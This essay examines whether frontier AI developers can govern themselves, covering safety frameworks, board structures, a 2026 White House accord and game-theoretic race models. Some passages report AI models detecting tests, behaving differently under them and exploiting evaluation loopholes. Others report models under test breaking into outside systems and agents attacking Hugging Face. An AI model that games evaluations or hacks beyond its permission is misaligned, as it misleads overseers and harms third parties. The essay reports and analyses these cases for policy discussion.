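# Can private AI developers govern themselves, and what would public-interest governance require?

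## Who can govern AI development, and why its consequences are hard to foresee

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and working practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses, such as medical devices or driverless cars, which regulators can often handle with existing laws and agencies. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are harder to fit into this system. They can write software or work through a scientific problem, and a few private companies build nearly all of them. These companies know more about their models than any government does, but they cannot reliably predict what a new one will do. This raises the questions of whether they can restrain themselves, given that a cautious firm may fear falling behind its rivals, and which institutions would serve the public if they cannot.

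### The companies at the frontier

In December 2026 the leading developers of frontier models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined index of benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaders are close, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Meta also ranks above the Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

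Kimi is an open-weight model, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, defines as one whose developer releases the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu also release models this way, whereas customers can use Claude or GPT only through the company's own service. How far the open models trail depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score, and on 3 December found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese gap could widen to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and American companies make their models harder to copy. These estimates don't include models that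 companies have built but not released. Even so, if the lag is in that range, a rule that binds only the leading companies has less than a year before models with comparable abilities are free to download.

Universities once did most AI research. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Much of the change is due to money. In 2021 the US government put $1.5 billion into non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

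### Why developers do not fully understand their own models

Engineers write the instructions in an ordinary computer program, and can usually trace a fault to particular lines. With a frontier model, they write a training procedure instead. The model starts as a vast array of numbers, called parameters or weights. The procedure has the model predict the next piece of a text, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Further rounds, known as post-training, use examples and rewards to make the model helpful or good at particular tasks. The model gains abilities such as finding flaws in software or explaining chemical reactions through these adjustments, without anyone writing rules for them. Engineers can look at every number in the finished model, but nobody can yet use those numbers to give a full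 account of how it will behave.

Developers therefore learn what they have built largely by trying it out. How models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It also describes large gains after training ends, from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A test under one set of conditions may therefore understate what a user with a bigger budget can get from the same model. In early December 2026 the US government and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after a run of advances in code-breaking.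 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from this, in *AI #197*, that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered beforehand.

Testing helps, but it covers only a sample of a model's possible uses. Suppose testers try 1,000 requests, drawn at random from the ways people will really use the model, and see no dangerous response. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 0.3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about three failures per thousand uses. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. At one request per person, that failure rate would mean about two million failures a week. Testers who know what to look for do better than random sampling because they can target the worst cases, but their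 results are much weaker evidence about dangers that nobody thought to test.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same under test as in use, which has become doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, adds that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Companies have already had to act on inconclusive results. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because testing had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

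### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave this predicament its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at once. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the book as saying that in a technology's early stages, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

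Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is hard because technologies have grown dependent on one another, so altering one means altering many others. Writers on AI describe the same problem. Bengio and colleagues call it an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Politics can make later change even harder. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing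 Frontier AI Development*, summarises work by the political economist Steven Callander, who models the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers learning enough to act and the industry gaining enough influence to shape the rules in its favour.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not stop at the dilemma or conclude that control was hopeless. He had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised favoring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected easily, and keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. By this standard, how a company releases a model matters a great deal. A company that finds a fault in a model can restrict or withdraw it if the model runs only on the company's own computers, though customers who have built on it will suffer. Once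 the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Wallsten describes this spread as permanent, but also credits open models with large benefits for research and for poorer countries.

Croy found a gap in this advice. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said we lack. Croy answered that prediction comes in degrees, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. Croy's view seems to describe AI in 2026 better than Collingridge's. Developers cannot list everything a model can do, but they have partial evidence about specific dangers such as biological weapons, which is enough to justify monitoring and staged releases before harm is proven.

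### Costs that fall on other people

Ignorance is one reason why a company's own judgement may fall short of what the public needs. Externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who are not party to it, are another, and they arise even when a company understands its product perfectly. For example, when a fraudster pays for an AI model and uses it to write convincing scam messages, the developer collects the fee and the victim bears the loss.

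Suppose, with invented figures, that a better fraud filter would cost the developer $10 million a year and spare the public $50 million in losses, of which only $2 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits or lost customers. The filter would be worth its cost to society, but the developer would lose $8 million by adopting it. The true figures are not currently known. Bengio and colleagues find that the misuse of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its scale are scarce. Externalities can also be good, as when a model speeds up research that benefits everyone, so a rule that holds a model back can also harm outsiders.

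### From self-governance to public laboratories

There are five broad ways to govern AI development. They differ in who writes the rules, who checks that developers follow them, and who can stop a model.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | The company | The company, or outsiders it invites | The company |
| Industry self-regulation | Companies jointly | The companies, or a body they run | Each company; the group can press or expel a member |
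| Supervised self-regulation | An industry-funded body, under a government agency that can change or override its rules | The industry-funded body, with the agency watching it | The body, within the powers the agency allows, or the agency |
| Binding regulation | Legislators, and the authority they empower | A public authority, or auditors who answer to it | The public authority, subject to the courts |
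| Public research body | Its public governors, for its own work only | Its own scientists, who may also test private models | The body itself, for models it builds; for private models, nobody there unless a law says so |

Self-governance is still the norm. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a company's models reach. Most of this work remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. In August 2026, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, saw no formal agreement among developers to slow down, but identified two structures that might slow them down. One was a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. The other was a standards body to test models across the industry, which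 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed and other AI leaders had endorsed. Where such schemes fall in the table depends mainly on whether a government could refuse a release and whether an agency could overrule the standards body.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that where governance is undeveloped, oversight falls to the courts, which apply existing rules on crime, contracts and liability for harm. Its example is Robert Morris, whom US prosecutors charged after he released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, and legislators who want to act earlier must decide what to regulate. The essay in Just Security distinguishes four options: extending data-protection law, writing rules for each sector, passing one general law on AI, or controlling the specialised computing hardware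 that training requires.

Unlike other bodies that might govern AI, public research bodies mainly produce knowledge or technology. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" call for a jointly funded laboratory modelled on Europe's particle-physics centre, with billions in shared equipment. Such a laboratory could train its own models but might still have no say over what private companies release.

### Five tests of public-interest governance

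Five tests, all familiar from the study of regulation, allow a comparison of these arrangements.

Independence comes first because the others are worth little without it. An overseer should be able to reach an unwelcome finding without losing its budget or harming its staff's future careers. Otherwise, the likely result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Wallsten observes that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus. Governments can compromise an overseer too. Wallsten notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its own AI Safety Institute in less than two years.

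An independent overseer still needs access to a company's models, to test results the company would rather not publish, and to records of how it uses its models internally before release. Wallsten, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, reports that policymakers currently have limited information about how companies find and manage risks in practice.

Making sense of the material also requires technical competence, which is scarce outside the companies. Two decades ago, about a fifth of new PhDs in AI went into industry. The Just Security essay puts the recent share at around 70%.

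The power to stop is the ability to halt training, block a release or withdraw a model already in use, even against the company's wishes. Its effectiveness depends on when it can be used. An authority that can act only after release has substantial control over a model running on the developer's computers but almost none over one whose weights are public.

Public accountability means that the body overseeing AI developers is itself overseen. That body must publish its reasons, companies and citizens must have a way to challenge its decisions, and elected officials must be able to replace the people in charge. Genus and Stirling would go further and give the public a say in the direction a technology takes, as well as redress when it does harm.

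A governance arrangement may do well on one test at the expense of another. The people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for the company that built it, or hope to, so a body that recruits for competence may become less independent. An agency that can block a model overnight can do so for bad reasons as easily as good ones, so accountability matters more as its power to block models grows.

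## The case for leaving governance to companies, competition and existing law

Private developers already do well on two of these five tests. They have full access to their own models, and they employ many of the people competent to judge those models. Some supporters of leaving governance to companies build on these advantages, arguing that a careful leader can raise standards across the industry. Others doubt that AI needs special institutions at all, and would rely on competition, existing law and stronger defences against harm. Their argument does not depend on companies being careful.

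### The race to the top

One argument for self-governance is that developers understand their models better than government does. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, has said that nobody in government can get AI oversight right and that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. A developer can watch a model during training and question the engineers who made each choice, while an outside regulator would have to piece this together from documents. Even writers who want a strong public role accept part of this argument. Fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, calls private participation indispensable for its technical knowledge, but objects that industry acting alone would be choosing values for everyone else.

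A developer can also rewrite its own rules within weeks of finding a new danger, while a legislature may take years. Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a version of this case after a summer in which AI models under test broke into other organisations' computer systems. According to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, they argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address such risks and prevent a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety for fear of losing to rivals that do.

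Knowledge and speed help only if companies have reasons to use them well. Defenders of self-governance point out that business customers avoid unreliable products, investors lose money in a scandal, and scarce researchers can leave for a rival they trust more. Courts can also make a careless company pay damages. Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025) lists questions that could decide who pays for a crash, including whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided it and whether the car met industry norms. If courts treat AI models similarly, a precaution the leading company adopts could become the norm, making a rival that skips it easier to sue.

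The fraud filter described earlier, which cost its developer $10 million a year and saved it only $2 million, illustrates how a race to the top could work. Suppose that banks prefer a model with the filter, and that their business brings in another $9 million a year in profit. The developer now gains $1 million a year by adopting it. Rivals that lose banks as customers have the same reason to add a filter, and the first developer has to improve its own to stay ahead. A race to the top needs buyers who can tell which models are safer and who care about the difference. Banks care about fraud against their own customers, but few buyers would pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

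Driverless cars provide some evidence that safety can help a company succeed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and the effect on its business is still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these outcomes. Four companies are a small sample, though, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which was a penalty from regulators rather than customers. The essay also notes that social media companies have arguably neglected safety without much harm to their business, because social harms are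 hard to trace to a particular product.

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and other companies have since done the same. They were partly imitating one another, but governments had also asked for these documents at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

The heads of the leading companies defend self-governance less strongly than Schmidt did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. In September Amodei went further and called for regulation of all American frontier developers, with third-party audits and permanent embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company). Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Altman agreed and committed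 OpenAI to embedded evaluators.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The details differ and often change, but the basic procedure is similar.

The company first describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. It then tests for this ability before release, and sometimes during training. It may give the model expert-level questions, or compare how well novices perform with the model and with only the internet. Because tests can miss an ability, a cautious company may act on a warning sign somewhat below the threshold.

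When a model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply a required safeguard. Some safeguards limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and closing suspicious accounts. Others protect the weights from theft, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. Finally, staff report on the test results and the safeguards, and senior executives decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain users or hold it back.

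Suppose, again with invented figures, that novices complete 20% of the steps in a planning exercise with the internet alone and 45% with a new model. The company's threshold is a doubling, so the model crosses it. The framework requires filters that stop 99.5% of dangerous requests, but the current ones stop 99%. Under its own rules, the company should improve the filters before a general release. It could release the model without improving them if it chose a harder exercise, a threshold of three times the baseline or a filter requirement of 99%. A framework commits a company to a procedure, but the company picks the tests and thresholds that determine how cautious the procedure is.

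This flexibility is deliberate. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Defenders can argue that a company gains little by keeping a rule its competitors ignore, but such a clause also allows each company's standards to fall with its rivals'. Fortune (2026) calls the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks serious efforts, but says both are limited because each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to reveal.

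### Boards that can say no to investors

A framework lasts only as long as the people who can overrule it choose to keep it. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, and could replace a board that gave up revenue by holding back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to weaken this pressure by running their businesses through public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

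Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trust elects a majority of the board, so investors who disliked a costly safety decision could not replace most of the directors by themselves, though amendments could change the trust's power.

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. One of Delaware's conditions requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

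Both designs make it easier for a board to be cautious, but neither requires it. They also do little for public accountability, since citizens cannot vote out a trustee or a director. OpenAI's structure gives public officials somewhat more influence, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Even legal control may not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but it had to take him back within days.

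### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations must build products, reorganise work and satisfy existing rules before a new ability has large effects. They therefore think most of the danger arises where people use AI, and that regulators are right to concentrate on those uses, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. Their argument does not depend on AI companies having trustees or careful founders.

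They illustrate their doubts about controls on the model itself with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker may ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive message. Each request is innocent, and neither reveals that the message is for a fraud. A developer that blocked such requests would also block ordinary marketing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The essay applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, where it favours controls on dangerous materials and equipment.

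Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. It includes early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is widespread, training costs keep falling and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They think it would also concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products that depend on it.

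They also have a political objection. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe vary enormously, and there are no similar past events to check them against. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help under many different assumptions about AI.

These arguments still allow for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that races to the bottom have been common in other industries and end when law makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. They want several regulators to enforce rules for each sector. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Competition policy also fits the approach. Ali points out in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control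 roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market and can favour some AI developers over others. He would apply the tools that American governments once used on railroads, such as requiring companies to treat customers equally and, if necessary, to separate their businesses.

In May 2026, the two authors replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued against proposals to let the government block the release of dangerous models. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause that harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They accept that such measures can be justified, but argue that a measure with more of these features needs stronger justification.

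Nuclear controls were an extraordinary intervention that required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rivals can match frontier abilities within months. Raschka's measurements of open-weight models support this estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government determined to control AI anyway would have to keep extending its powers, first to open models and eventually to published research. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later abandoned those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

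Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that controls could not keep dangerous abilities scarce for long, but a weaker case for leaving development alone. A delay of a few months may be valuable if defenders use it to repair hospitals' and power companies' software, and they agree that tests before release could provide that time. The incidents of summer 2026 are a harder problem for their argument. Their 2025 essay argued that an unreliable system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, but in these incidents the testing itself caused harm before any customer had used the model. Existing law can respond, though a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Nautilus reports that a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

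The authors also concede that resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to act together, and they describe the American record as underwhelming. The federal government had not taken concrete action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support. The authors acknowledge that some of their proposals, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

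### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
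- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into law. Each company designs its own controls, so the accord is a form of self-governance, but the joint standard-setting adds the beginnings of industry self-regulation. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, finds the accord very similar to the voluntary commitments of 2023. He adds that companies promised to embed outside experts in development, but the four layers require only an outside auditor or evaluator, who could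 visit once a year.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended it as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

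The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the promises may have legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer publicly promises an independent audit and never arranges one, the FTC could argue that the developer misled customers who relied on the promise. A typical case ends in an order to change the practice, and the company can be fined if it breaks the order. The idea also has support from people who do not oppose regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, described the FTC as charged with enforcing the 2023 commitments in *Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023).

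Cato also argues that audits can find a weakness before it harms anyone, and that companies can choose a capable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that if something does go wrong, the audit record may help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. However, letting companies choose their auditors can make those auditors less independent, because an auditor that depends on a company for repeat business may be reluctant to give it a bad report.

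The accord's wording makes an FTC case harder. A former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies examined it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". Government lawyers would normally replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall", because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief. A later line is firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", but the commission would still have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", which the accord does not define.

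Cato also objects that the accord doesn't bind new developers that haven't signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may later govern them. A court might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but this would take time. Cato is more troubled that the accord doesn't limit the government's power. It doesn't establish who decides if controls are robust, or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. The government might fine a company or force its model off the market with export controls, as it had already done to Anthropic. Cato warns that such wide discretion invites abuse.

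Brookings has published the main case against the accord. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In an earlier Brookings piece, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argued that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion". He pointed to international rules on money laundering, which work because countries that break them face blacklisting, and on bank capital, which work because national regulators enforce them.

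Defenders can reply that somebody has to define adequate oversight, and that companies are the first to learn what it must cover. The accord's clause on unintended hacking came within weeks of companies disclosing such incidents, much faster than most legislatures could have acted. Defenders can add that the FTC and the courts can already enforce companies' public promises to some extent, and that the signatories remain open to legislation once the standards have proved useful. They can also draw on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to say that tougher rules for a few American companies would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months.

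The reply about expertise is good, but it supports giving companies a large part in writing the rules, and Wheeler accepts that they should take part. The reply about enforcement is weaker. If the FTC can punish only broken promises, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by making vaguer promises, and the agency cannot punish a developer that has promised nothing. Homeland Security News Wire also points out that the accord does not change the signatories' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities.

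## The argument that private restraint fails under competition

Critics of self-governance start from the commercial incentives that the White House accord left in place. They argue that companies can end up racing even if all their leaders would like to go slower, because each would lose by slowing down alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said that it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement is hard when both sides want it.

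### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company that built it.
2. Nobody knows how much caution is enough, so there is no agreed standard to hold a company to, and the company can explain away each warning.
3. Restraint costs the company that practises it.
4. Being first pays disproportionately.
5. The people who judge the risk profit from going on.

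If all five are true, a company that follows its own interests will take more risk than the public would accept, and its rivals will push it to take still more.

The fraud filter showed how a developer can save money at strangers' expense. Courts can make a company pay for such harm, but only up to what it owns. A company worth $500 billion that causes $2 trillion in damage can pay at most a quarter of it. Companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They add that a careful company pays for extra testing and research, gives up some lucrative products and may release its model later. The delay hurts most if the first company to market can lock in customers, keep its methods secret or secure scarce chips and researchers.

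The lack of a known safe level makes it hard to hold anyone to account. An engineer can compare the load on a bridge with a published limit. When an AI model behaves badly in a test, its developer can say the test was unrealistic, and when a model causes an accident, its developer can say the fault was a one-off and has been fixed. Either explanation may be true, but the people choosing the explanation often own shares in the company.

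Honest disagreement can have a similar effect. Five companies might estimate the chance of a serious accident at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16% when the true chance is 10%. If each would go ahead when its estimate was below 5%, one company would do so, even though the estimates are right on average. The other four would then have a rival to catch up with.

The race depends on only two of the premises, that restraint is costly and that being first brings an advantage. If customers reward safety by more than it costs, as the banks did in the earlier example, competition makes companies more careful. If followers do as well as leaders, a company loses nothing by waiting. Askell and colleagues take this second possibility seriously, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first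 brings at least a moderate advantage.

The remaining premises affect how much damage a race does and how hard it is to stop. If all the harm fell on the companies themselves, they would still have a reason to race, but outsiders would not suffer. A monopoly would still spend too little on protecting outsiders, so ending the race would not solve the whole problem. If experts agreed on a safe level, companies could write it into a contract and courts could enforce it. Independent judges of risk would remove one source of bias, but a company could ignore their findings unless the judges had the power to stop it.

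### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3.

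The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit *µ* represents the importance of skill. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting corners on safety rarely changes who wins.

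Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

Suppose two teams, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. A win is worth 0.8 on average and a loss is worth nothing, so the extra chance adds 0.008 to the team's expected payoff. But in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces the expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains overall from the cut, and the other team can make the same calculation. Further cuts stop being worthwhile at a safety level of 0.5, where the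 gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time. The same cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, but the team's expected loss from the cut falls from 0.005 to 0.002, because the team is less likely to cause the disaster. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

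Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

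Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row because losing to a rival matters less. Knowledge increases it because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Suppose that everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1 and the strongest team leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing 0.29. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.2, where the runner-up could not get ahead even by choosing 0. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Extra teams make close races more likely, since the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

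These patterns have exceptions. In the table, when enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability create less danger than teams that know only their own. More teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

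These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on invented values for skill and enmity. The model also leaves out the public, assumes that each added unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, and allows each team only one choice. Its main contribution is to show that teams may take enormous risks even though they understand them perfectly and a disaster would destroy everything they hoped to gain.

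### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. A race therefore depends on payoffs that people can change. The paper identifies five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate:

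- **High trust:** it is more confident that its rival will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** it expects more from both companies cooperating.
- **Low exposure:** it loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not.
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by exploiting a rival that cooperates.
- **Shared downside:** it expects a worse result if neither cooperates.

Suppose companies A and B can each develop a model carefully or cut corners. The table gives made-up profits in billions of dollars.

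| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 0, B earns 10 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 10, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Company A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does: 10 rather than 8 if B is careful, and 4 rather than 0 if B cuts corners. The same is true of B, so both cut corners and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each by being careful. Trust alone doesn't help, because A would earn more by cutting corners even if it were certain that B would be careful.

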